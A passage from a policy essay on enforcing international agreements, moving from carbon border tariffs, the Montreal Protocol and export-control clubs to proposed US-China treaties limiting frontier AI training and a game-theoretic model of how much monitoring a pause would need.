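One country's costs show why the highest price fails. Suppose a country emits a billion tons a year and each $25 on the carbon price cuts its emissions by 5%. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing and the most expensive cost the full price, so the average cost is about half the price. At $25 a ton, the country cuts 50 million tons at a total cost of about $0.6 billion. At $50, it cuts twice as much at twice the average cost, for a total of $2.5 billion, and at $100 the total is $10 billion. If the country sells $200 billion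 worth of goods to the club, a 3% tariff costs it at most $6 billion. It should join if the price is $25 or $50, but not if it is $100.

The penalty also depends on the club's size. If the club were smaller and bought only $50 billion of the country's goods, the same tariff would cost the country no more than $1.5 billion, and the country would stay out at a price of $50. Each new member raises the tariff's cost to countries still outside, so in this case enforcement gets stronger as the membership grows.

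The tariff can also pay for itself, which punishments usually don't. Foreign sellers lower their prices to stay in a large market, and the importing country collects the revenue. But the gain disappears if the outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but that change would require much of the cooperation that the club is meant to produce.

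No government has built a club like this. The Climate Club that the G7 founded in December 2022 has attracted more than 40 members, but it has no common carbon price and no tariff.

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism comes closer. It charges importers for the emissions released in making certain goods abroad, mainly iron and steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers. The charge follows the price of permits in the EU's own carbon market. It applies to goods imported since January 2026, but importers will only start buying the certificates to pay for it in February 2027. The EU still gives its own producers many free permits, so it allows importers a similar deduction, which will shrink to zero by 2034.

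The EU designed its carbon border charge to stop leakage, and the charge is a weak penalty for staying out of an agreement. Suppose a country sells €100 billion of goods to the EU, including €5 billion of steel, or about 7 million tonnes. If each tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions and permits cost €75, the full charge after 2034 would be about €1.1 billion. A 3% tariff on everything the country sells to the EU could cost it up to €3 billion. The country could also reduce the charge without changing its policies, by selling its cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere.

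The border charge gives governments one reason to put a price on carbon. The EU subtracts from the charge any carbon price a producer has already paid at home, so a government that introduces one keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up its own carbon market. Turkey had other reasons too, and one country's decision is weak evidence of the charge's effect.

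Outsiders have also objected. Russia filed a WTO complaint against the charge in May 2025, and India has repeatedly called it unfair to developing countries. In August 2025, as part of a wider trade deal, the EU promised the United States to seek more flexibility in how it applies the rules. Countries with the most power to retaliate may therefore end up paying less.

### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

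When the Montreal Protocol entered into force in 1989, its members (29 states and the European Community) consumed 82% of the world's CFCs, according to Gilligan. But factories could still move to countries outside the treaty and sell CFCs back to its members.

The protocol therefore restricted trade with outsiders. From 1990 members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. They also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

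The ten-state example shows how such a rule can lead every state to join. Suppose that trade with each other state is worth 1 to a country, and that members and outsiders do not trade. An outsider gets 1 from each member's action and 1 from trade with each other outsider, so it always gets 9. In a group of seven, a member gets 7 from the members' actions and 6 from trade with them, and spends 3, for a net 10. An eighth state would get 12 by joining, and once all ten have joined, each gets 16. But in a group of six, a member gets only 8, less than the 9 it would get outside, so it would rather leave, and the agreement collapses. The rule can produce either full membership or none, which fits Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory finding that linking trade to a public good may help or hurt.

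In this example the members also lose something when they stop trading with an outsider, so they might not carry out the threat. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were more credible because they applied only to CFCs and related products, and because the members' own chemical companies, which had to stop making CFCs, did not want to compete with cheap imports. Members could also restrict trade with one another, as the threat to Russia showed.

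It is hard to say how much of the treaty's growth came from the trade rules, because the members also offered money. In 1990 they set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, on top of a ten-year delay in those countries' obligations. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had made clear that they expected financial help. South Korea, whose export industries had more to fear from trade restrictions, also joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. As Barrett warned, the ozone treaty was also an easy case. Even if the trade threat alone had brought states in, few would have lost much by joining.

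### Treaties that wait for enough members

In the example with trade, the first states to join would lose if the others did not follow. A treaty can protect them by taking effect only after a minimum number have ratified. If the ten states set the minimum at seven, the first six risk nothing, and the seventh brings into force an agreement that all seven prefer to staying outside. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals to take effect.

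A minimum participation clause can help even without trade penalties. If the ten states agree that nobody has to act until all ten have ratified, a state that refuses gets nothing instead of a free ride, so each state ratifies and gains 7. Gilligan in effect assumes this. Most treaties require fewer than all states to ratify, and *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009) uses a three-stage model to explain why even governments that would like to free-ride accept such a clause. Governments in the model choose the minimum before deciding whether to sign, and the resulting group includes only some of the states and would not hold together without the clause.

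A high minimum for entry into force gives power to the states needed to reach it. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by industrial countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, several months after the EU had agreed to terms for its entry into the WTO. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is stricter and requires ratification by all 44 named states with nuclear technology. This covers nearly every capable state, but it also lets any one of them keep the treaty out of force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, bringing the number of missing ratifications to nine.

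The threat behind a minimum may not be credible either. If nine of the ten states have ratified and the last refuses, the nine would each get 6 by going ahead without it, so they have good reason to change the rule, and the last state knows this. The clause also does nothing about members that leave or cheat after the treaty takes effect, unless it lets the others stop complying too.

### Small clubs of suppliers

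Some agreements restrict membership to the few countries that make something dangerous. CoCom, the Western committee on exports to the Soviet bloc, began work in 1950 and never had more than 17 members. Its members sometimes disagreed on the rules. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter controls on China that the United States wanted, and other members soon did the same.

CoCom's best-known breach involved companies from two member countries. Between 1982 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the electronic controls. Toshiba Machine had described the machines as simpler models that needed no special approval. Although CoCom had very few governments to watch, all of them close allies, it did not notice the breach for more than a year, and it learned of the sale from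 a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal.

CoCom had no penalties of its own. Japan prosecuted employees of Toshiba Machine and temporarily barred the company from exporting to communist countries. The United States, which had to find those submarines, went further. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years and prohibited the US government from buying from their parent companies, even though both companies were from allied countries. CoCom's small membership did not guarantee punishment, but it included one government with a strong enough interest to impose it.

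CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994 and two years later helped to found the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia. Each member government decides on its own exports, and changes to the arrangement's control lists need consensus. Since 2022 Russia has blocked many proposed additions, and some of the other members have coordinated new controls outside the arrangement, in effect returning to a smaller group.

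The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven countries first met in 1975 to agree on conditions for nuclear exports, and the group has since grown to 48. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it too decides by consensus.

When Russia decided to sell uranium fuel for India's reactors at Tarapur, 32 of the 34 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time said the sale would be inconsistent with the group's guidelines. Russia delivered the fuel in 2001 anyway, and nobody punished it. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group, over objections from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, to exempt India from the rule that recipients must accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. China, which had joined in 2004, then agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan and said an older contract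 covered them. Several members disputed this, but construction went ahead.

The responses to Toshiba and Tarapur probably differed more because of what was at stake than because of the number of members. The machine tool sales directly hurt the United States, which could punish two companies without damaging much else. Russia's supply of fuel to Tarapur weakened a rule that all the suppliers valued but did little immediate harm to any of them, and acting against Russia could have seriously harmed their own interests.

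Both clubs also faced suppliers outside their membership. The United States pressed neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland to adopt controls similar to CoCom's, because they could make many of the same goods. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a secret network that sold enrichment equipment to Libya and others. The network ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and shipped them through Dubai. Some of its other suppliers worked in member countries, so admitting Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates would not have stopped it completely.

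### What the excluded states can do

A club may control an activity at first and lose that control as other countries develop. The Paris Club is a group of creditor governments, now 22, that since 1956 have coordinated their response when a debtor country cannot repay them. By agreeing on equal terms, they keep any one creditor from holding out for full payment while the rest grant relief. China never joined, and by the late 2010s developing countries owed it more than they owed all the Paris Club governments combined. Debt relief from the members could then end up only helping a debtor pay China. In 2020 the G20, which includes China, had to create a wider framework for negotiating these debts.

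Excluded governments can also reject rules they had no part in writing. Many developing countries regard the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel that denies them the peaceful nuclear technology the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised. This makes it harder to persuade them to tighten their own export laws, which the group needs them to do to prevent leakage.

An agreement also gives inspectors no right to enter a country that has not joined. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no inspectors and depends on the IAEA, which has access to nearly every country because nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had a secret weapons programme, the IAEA could examine the equipment and trace the suppliers. A small club can therefore control exports while a much larger treaty gives inspectors access, and neither could easily replace the other.

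A narrow agreement may also achieve less in total even if its members keep it perfectly. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models states that build up a shared benefit over time. In that model, narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones, but the broad ones leave every state better off. This is only one model, but the comparison with Barrett's consensus treaty came out the same way, though by a much smaller margin.

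Finally, a smaller group has fewer members to share the burden of punishment and more outsiders who can profit from it. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States cut its grain sales to the Soviets. Canada, Australia and the European Community agreed not to replace the grain, but Argentina refused to take part. It sold most of its exported grain to the Soviet Union that year, at a premium, while American farmers lost one of their largest customers.

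## How many states matter for an agreement on advanced AI

A state outside an agreement on advanced AI could undermine it if its companies train the most capable models, if it hosts very large data centres, or if it controls a stage of chip production. As of late 2026, only American and Chinese companies train models at or near the frontier, meaning the level of the best models at a given time. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Dror Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. Companies in France, South Korea, Canada and a few other countries train their own large models, but these are well behind.

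### Who has the computing power and the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. If the 72% and 10% shares are right, the Herfindahl index gives an effective number of just under two countries, however the others divide the rest.

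Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they had only a marginal share of AI clusters. More countries are set to host large data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists planned data centres of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, and the United Arab Emirates is building a campus that it wants to expand to five gigawatts.

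A government that hosts a data centre may have little control over what happens inside it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between where a company has its headquarters and where it operates. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and some of it is abroad. If one of them runs a data centre in Malaysia, the Malaysian government can let inspectors in, but the American government probably has more influence over what the company does there.

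Several more states matter because of their role in chip production. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the wafers and chemicals. Each of these countries could slow down a state that is close to training a frontier model, though none is close to training one itself.

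The count is therefore two if it includes only states that train frontier models, about seven if it adds the chip suppliers, and perhaps fifteen if it also adds the main hosts of large data centres. The last number is a rough guess because it depends on how large a data centre has to be to count.

Taiwan is one of the seven, but it could hardly sign a treaty alongside China in the usual way, because China claims it as Chinese territory and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agreement might need a similar arrangement. The United States could also restrict TSMC through its own export rules, as it already does.

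### How far behind the others are

Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that American labs lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months. Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by a similar margin. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, the numbers that training produces, and run it on their own hardware. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days these models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

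Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on its general index of capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for an agreement about dangerous uses. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the longer figure is the better guide.

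All these figures show how soon other people can get a model as good as an earlier frontier model, not how soon another country could build one. A government can download Kimi, for example, without employing anyone who could have trained it.

### What keeps the number small

Cost alone prevents most states from developing advanced AI. Anthropic, a leading American lab, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, its annual spending on computing would exceed the military budgets of all but about fifteen governments.

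A state with the money still has to get the chips. China has tried harder than anyone to make its own, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

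The largest data centres use as much electricity as a big city, which also limits where companies can build them. But cheap power is not enough to make a country a serious host. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing computing power differs between them by only 12% to 20%, because most of that cost is hardware, which is priced about the same everywhere. A small disadvantage in financing, regulation or trust can cancel out the benefit of cheap electricity. Electricity matters more to the contest between the US and China. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how China's enormous power-building programme could help it narrow the gap.

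### What could raise it

The cost of a given AI capability falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $77,000 next year and $450 in three years. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

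These are mostly estimates of what it costs to run a model, while training a new frontier model keeps getting more expensive. Their effect on the number of states that matter therefore depends on what an agreement forbids. Very few states could breach a ban on training anything more capable than the current best models, but more states each year could breach a ban on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon.

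Open release speeds this up. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The leading open models used to come from the American company Meta, but the ones people now discuss all come from China, according to Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026).

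Developers can also copy part of a model's ability without its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation, and American companies have accused Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale. A state might also steal the weights, which would spare it the whole cost of training, but it would still need chips to run the model.

Chips also reach countries that are not supposed to have them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded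 only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

### The American rule on rented computing

Companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Chinese developers have used data centres in other countries to work with chips that the United States would not let them import. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security brought in a rule to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

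The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power. An H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a tiny number for a frontier developer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The department now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

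If the rule works, it will keep the number of capable states down. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. But the rule covers only suppliers who know how the chips will be used, and a data centre operator may not know who is behind a customer.

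American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In January 2026 the same department had made it easier to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, by reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The Biden administration created an export category for model weights in January 2025, the next administration declined to enforce it, and the November rule abolished it. A partner that agreed to limits in return for access to chips would have reason to ask how long the access would last.

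### The bodies that already exist

Governments have set up several international bodies on AI, but none that includes both the United States and China has any power over them.

| Body | Members | United States | China | Power to verify or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | No | Yes | None in its stated purpose |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Yes | Yes | None |
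| Council of Europe convention on AI | European and other states, and the EU | Signed in 2024 | No | Members report on themselves, with no penalties |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | 10 founding members | Yes | No | None |

Twenty-nine states signed the treaty for the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. It will be based in Shanghai, and its founding members include Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and many African and Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China says the organization's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance. Analysts see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, so most of its members could not breach an agreement on frontier models. Most of the chip suppliers are not members.

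The UN dialogue has the widest membership, but governments only exchange views there and cannot take binding decisions. The Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires members to oversee AI at home and report to one another, but it exempts national security and most research and development, where a dangerous training run would take place. The safety institutes have the most technical knowledge. Their staff test models together and compare methods, but their network gives them no right to inspect another member's companies.

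### What the two governments want

At the UN dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Trump has since softened a little. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation".

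China's government is more favourable to international rules, at least in public. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. In the same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither statement commits China to accept limits or inspectors. China also supports open models, which would be hard to reconcile with an agreement that restricted their release.

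Trump's rejection of an international scheme does not necessarily rule out a deal with China alone. In July the US and Chinese governments were preparing their first official AI talks since he returned to office.

### Starting with two, or with everyone

Together, the United States and China have about 82% of the computing power that Epoch AI counted. Two governments can negotiate faster than 190, and neither could rely on another member to punish violations. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. In Parrack's view, having about nine times as much computing power as China matters more than a few months of research, because it lets the United States run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack also considers risks, including that China might pool its computing power while American companies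 could not, or that export controls might fail.

The same imbalance could also make China reluctant to join. If both countries stopped where they are, China would be agreeing to stay in second place, and it may want chips or something else in return. A bilateral agreement would also leave out the chip suppliers and the other countries that host computing power. Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's computing power, Europe about 5%, and the remaining countries other than the United States about 11%. The states left out would then have slightly more than China, and American or Chinese companies could move restricted work to them.

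A broad agreement would close off some of those places before companies had built much there. A government with no large data centres gives up little by promising to admit inspectors, and may be less willing once it has an industry to protect. Broad membership might also avoid the kind of resentment that many developing countries feel towards the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Few of the extra members would need much monitoring at first. But all of them would have a say in the text, and the slowest could delay an agreement while the two leading countries kept training AI models.

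*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026) describes a different group, a coalition of democracies that would use their computing power to pull ahead in AI. The coalition could include nearly all the chip suppliers, and its members would share more interests than the United States and China do. It could limit what China can build but could not get China to promise anything, and China is the state that American officials most fear would race ahead if the United States slowed down.

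How urgently an agreement between the United States and China needs other states to join depends largely on whether it covers open release. Most countries get their most capable models by downloading or renting what American and Chinese companies have built. If the two governments restricted release as well as training, they would slow the spread of new capabilities to other countries. But they could do nothing about the models people have already downloaded, which other developers can keep improving with whatever chips they have.

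## How proposed AI agreements would detect and punish a breach

No government has yet agreed to limit how capable its companies' AI models can become, but researchers have proposed several agreements that would set such limits. The proposals differ over who would belong, what inspectors would check, who would decide whether a member had broken the rules, and who would punish a member that had.

### A treaty led by two countries

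Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

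The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and its members would pay the whole regular budget. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, but they want nearly every state to join the treaty. They estimate that a pact between the two powers alone would last perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. The two could attract other states by offering them security and access to AI computing for permitted uses. The coalition would also be a club, because members would not sell AI chips to outsiders.

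Inspectors would mainly monitor computing power. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. The draft bans any run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, members would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

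But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that the small cluster would need two years to train today would take it less than four weeks three years from now. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient. Such research is much harder to monitor, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it. The treaty would rely on intelligence services, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum.

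Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and the draft makes no exception when a council member is the suspect. Read literally, the draft lets the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it broke the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

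So each of these two countries would, in practice, judge whether the other had complied. The treaty's technical staff would pass everything they learned to both governments, and each would run its own verification effort. A council finding could lead to closer monitoring, the surrender of chips, or sanctions. If a member had credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence, it could also act without the council's approval, by sabotaging the project, seizing its chips, or bombing its data centres. The draft calls these "Protective Actions". They are supposed to be a last resort and to stop once the threat has ended, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

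Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a member could leave with a year's notice. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and the other members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal is a difficult problem. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

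### Sabotage, hardware and audits

Plan A, a scenario from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, involves only the United States and China. As Gan describes it, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, then pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres.

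Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that deterrence could work without a treaty. A state that tries to dominate AI on its own should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. Each state would rely on its own spies, judge for itself whether to act, and bear the risks of any attack it made.

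A state can sabotage only the projects it knows about, an objection reflected in the title of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Without inspectors, the state also has to guess how far a rival has got, so it might attack too late or start a war over a project that posed no threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

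Engineers could also build part of the enforcement into the chips. Under the 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a secure processor would check how the owner uses an AI chip and block forbidden uses. Scher and colleagues mention stronger versions, including switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, and licences that expire unless several countries renew them. A government could then punish a breach by declining to renew a licence. This resembles the laboratory experiment by Duell and colleagues in which groups cooperated well once a computer applied the punishment automatically.

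Today's chips have only limited protections of this kind, so Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have physical access. Off switches would also create a new danger, because in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, either country could use them to cripple much of the other's economy.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. A finding could be more believable if the auditor worked for neither government. But an audit can only establish that a company broke a limit, and some government would still have to respond.

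| Proposal | Members | Monitoring | Who judges a breach | Who punishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Chips, training runs and research | The council, by consensus, or a member that decides to act alone | The council or individual members |
| Plan A, as Gan models it | The United States and China | Chips, data centres and training runs | Nobody has to, because the model assumes accurate public findings | The other country, by resuming development |
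| Deterrence by sabotage | None | Spying by each state | Each state for itself | Any rival willing to attack |
| Safeguards in chips | States that agree to install them | How owners use the chips | Rules that members set in advance | The hardware, or members that withhold a licence |

### Proving that a breach occurred

Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a run would be extremely difficult to hide from inspectors who worked alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres and could question them. This is plausible for sites the inspectors know about, but a government that wanted to cheat would more likely use an undeclared one.

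Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In the talks before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not figures from technical experts. The two sides could not agree, so the treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could cover large data centres but leave out research for the same reason.

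Evidence of a breach will often be ambiguous. Inspectors might find an undeclared cluster of chips but not know what its owner had used it for. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) argues that a company that promises to pause only while others do must act on unclear evidence about what the others are doing, which companies seldom do. Governments act on unclear intelligence more often, though sometimes unwisely.

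Agreeing beforehand on what counts as evidence can leave less room for argument. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs linked to enforceable brakes. Someone in each government would then need the authority to declare that a warning sign had appeared. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models, and China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. A finding could get stuck between ministries before the other country heard about it.

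### When monitoring is worth what it costs

Gan works out when two countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the model, one country is six months behind the other. Both have paused, and each can keep to the pause or secretly resume. Each country's payoff depends on what both do.

| Outcome | Payoff in Gan's example |
|---|---|
| T: it resumes secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
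| C: both pause | 2.5 |
| R: both race | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan chose these values as an illustration and did not estimate them from data. Gan assumes that control of advanced AI is worth four times as much to a country as everything else it gains by surviving, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances, and 40% if both race.

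A country that secretly resumes succeeds unless the other finds out within the response window, which lasts w months. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, the chance of missing the breach is e^(−mw). A violator that escapes gets T. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes as well, and both get R. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T

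which is the same as

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

The countries also have to be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each of them η × m, and neither will spend more than it gains from the agreement, so

m ≤ (C − R)/η

An agreement can hold only if some level of monitoring, m, satisfies both conditions. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so m has to be at least 0.032. Gan sets η at 27, so the countries will pay for an m of up to 0.056, and the agreement can hold.

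A violator loses 1.5 if the other country catches it in time and gains 0.7 if not, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. But if a government cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries paid as much as they were willing to, a breach at the start of the pause would have a 51% chance of success by the same formula. Those odds are a poor safeguard against a leader who miscalculates, especially in a treaty meant to prevent human extinction.

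Some writers doubt that governments would be tempted to cheat. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to go after the stag does best to join in.

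Gan's example becomes a stag hunt if the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone rises from 20% to more than 34%. Cheating would then be worse than pausing even if nobody could detect it, and each country would pause if it were confident that the other was pausing too. Gan does not calculate this threshold, but it follows from the payoff formula. The need for monitoring therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks its own AI project would be, and a government that trusts its engineers may put the danger well below 34%.

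### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to respond.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for it |
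|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

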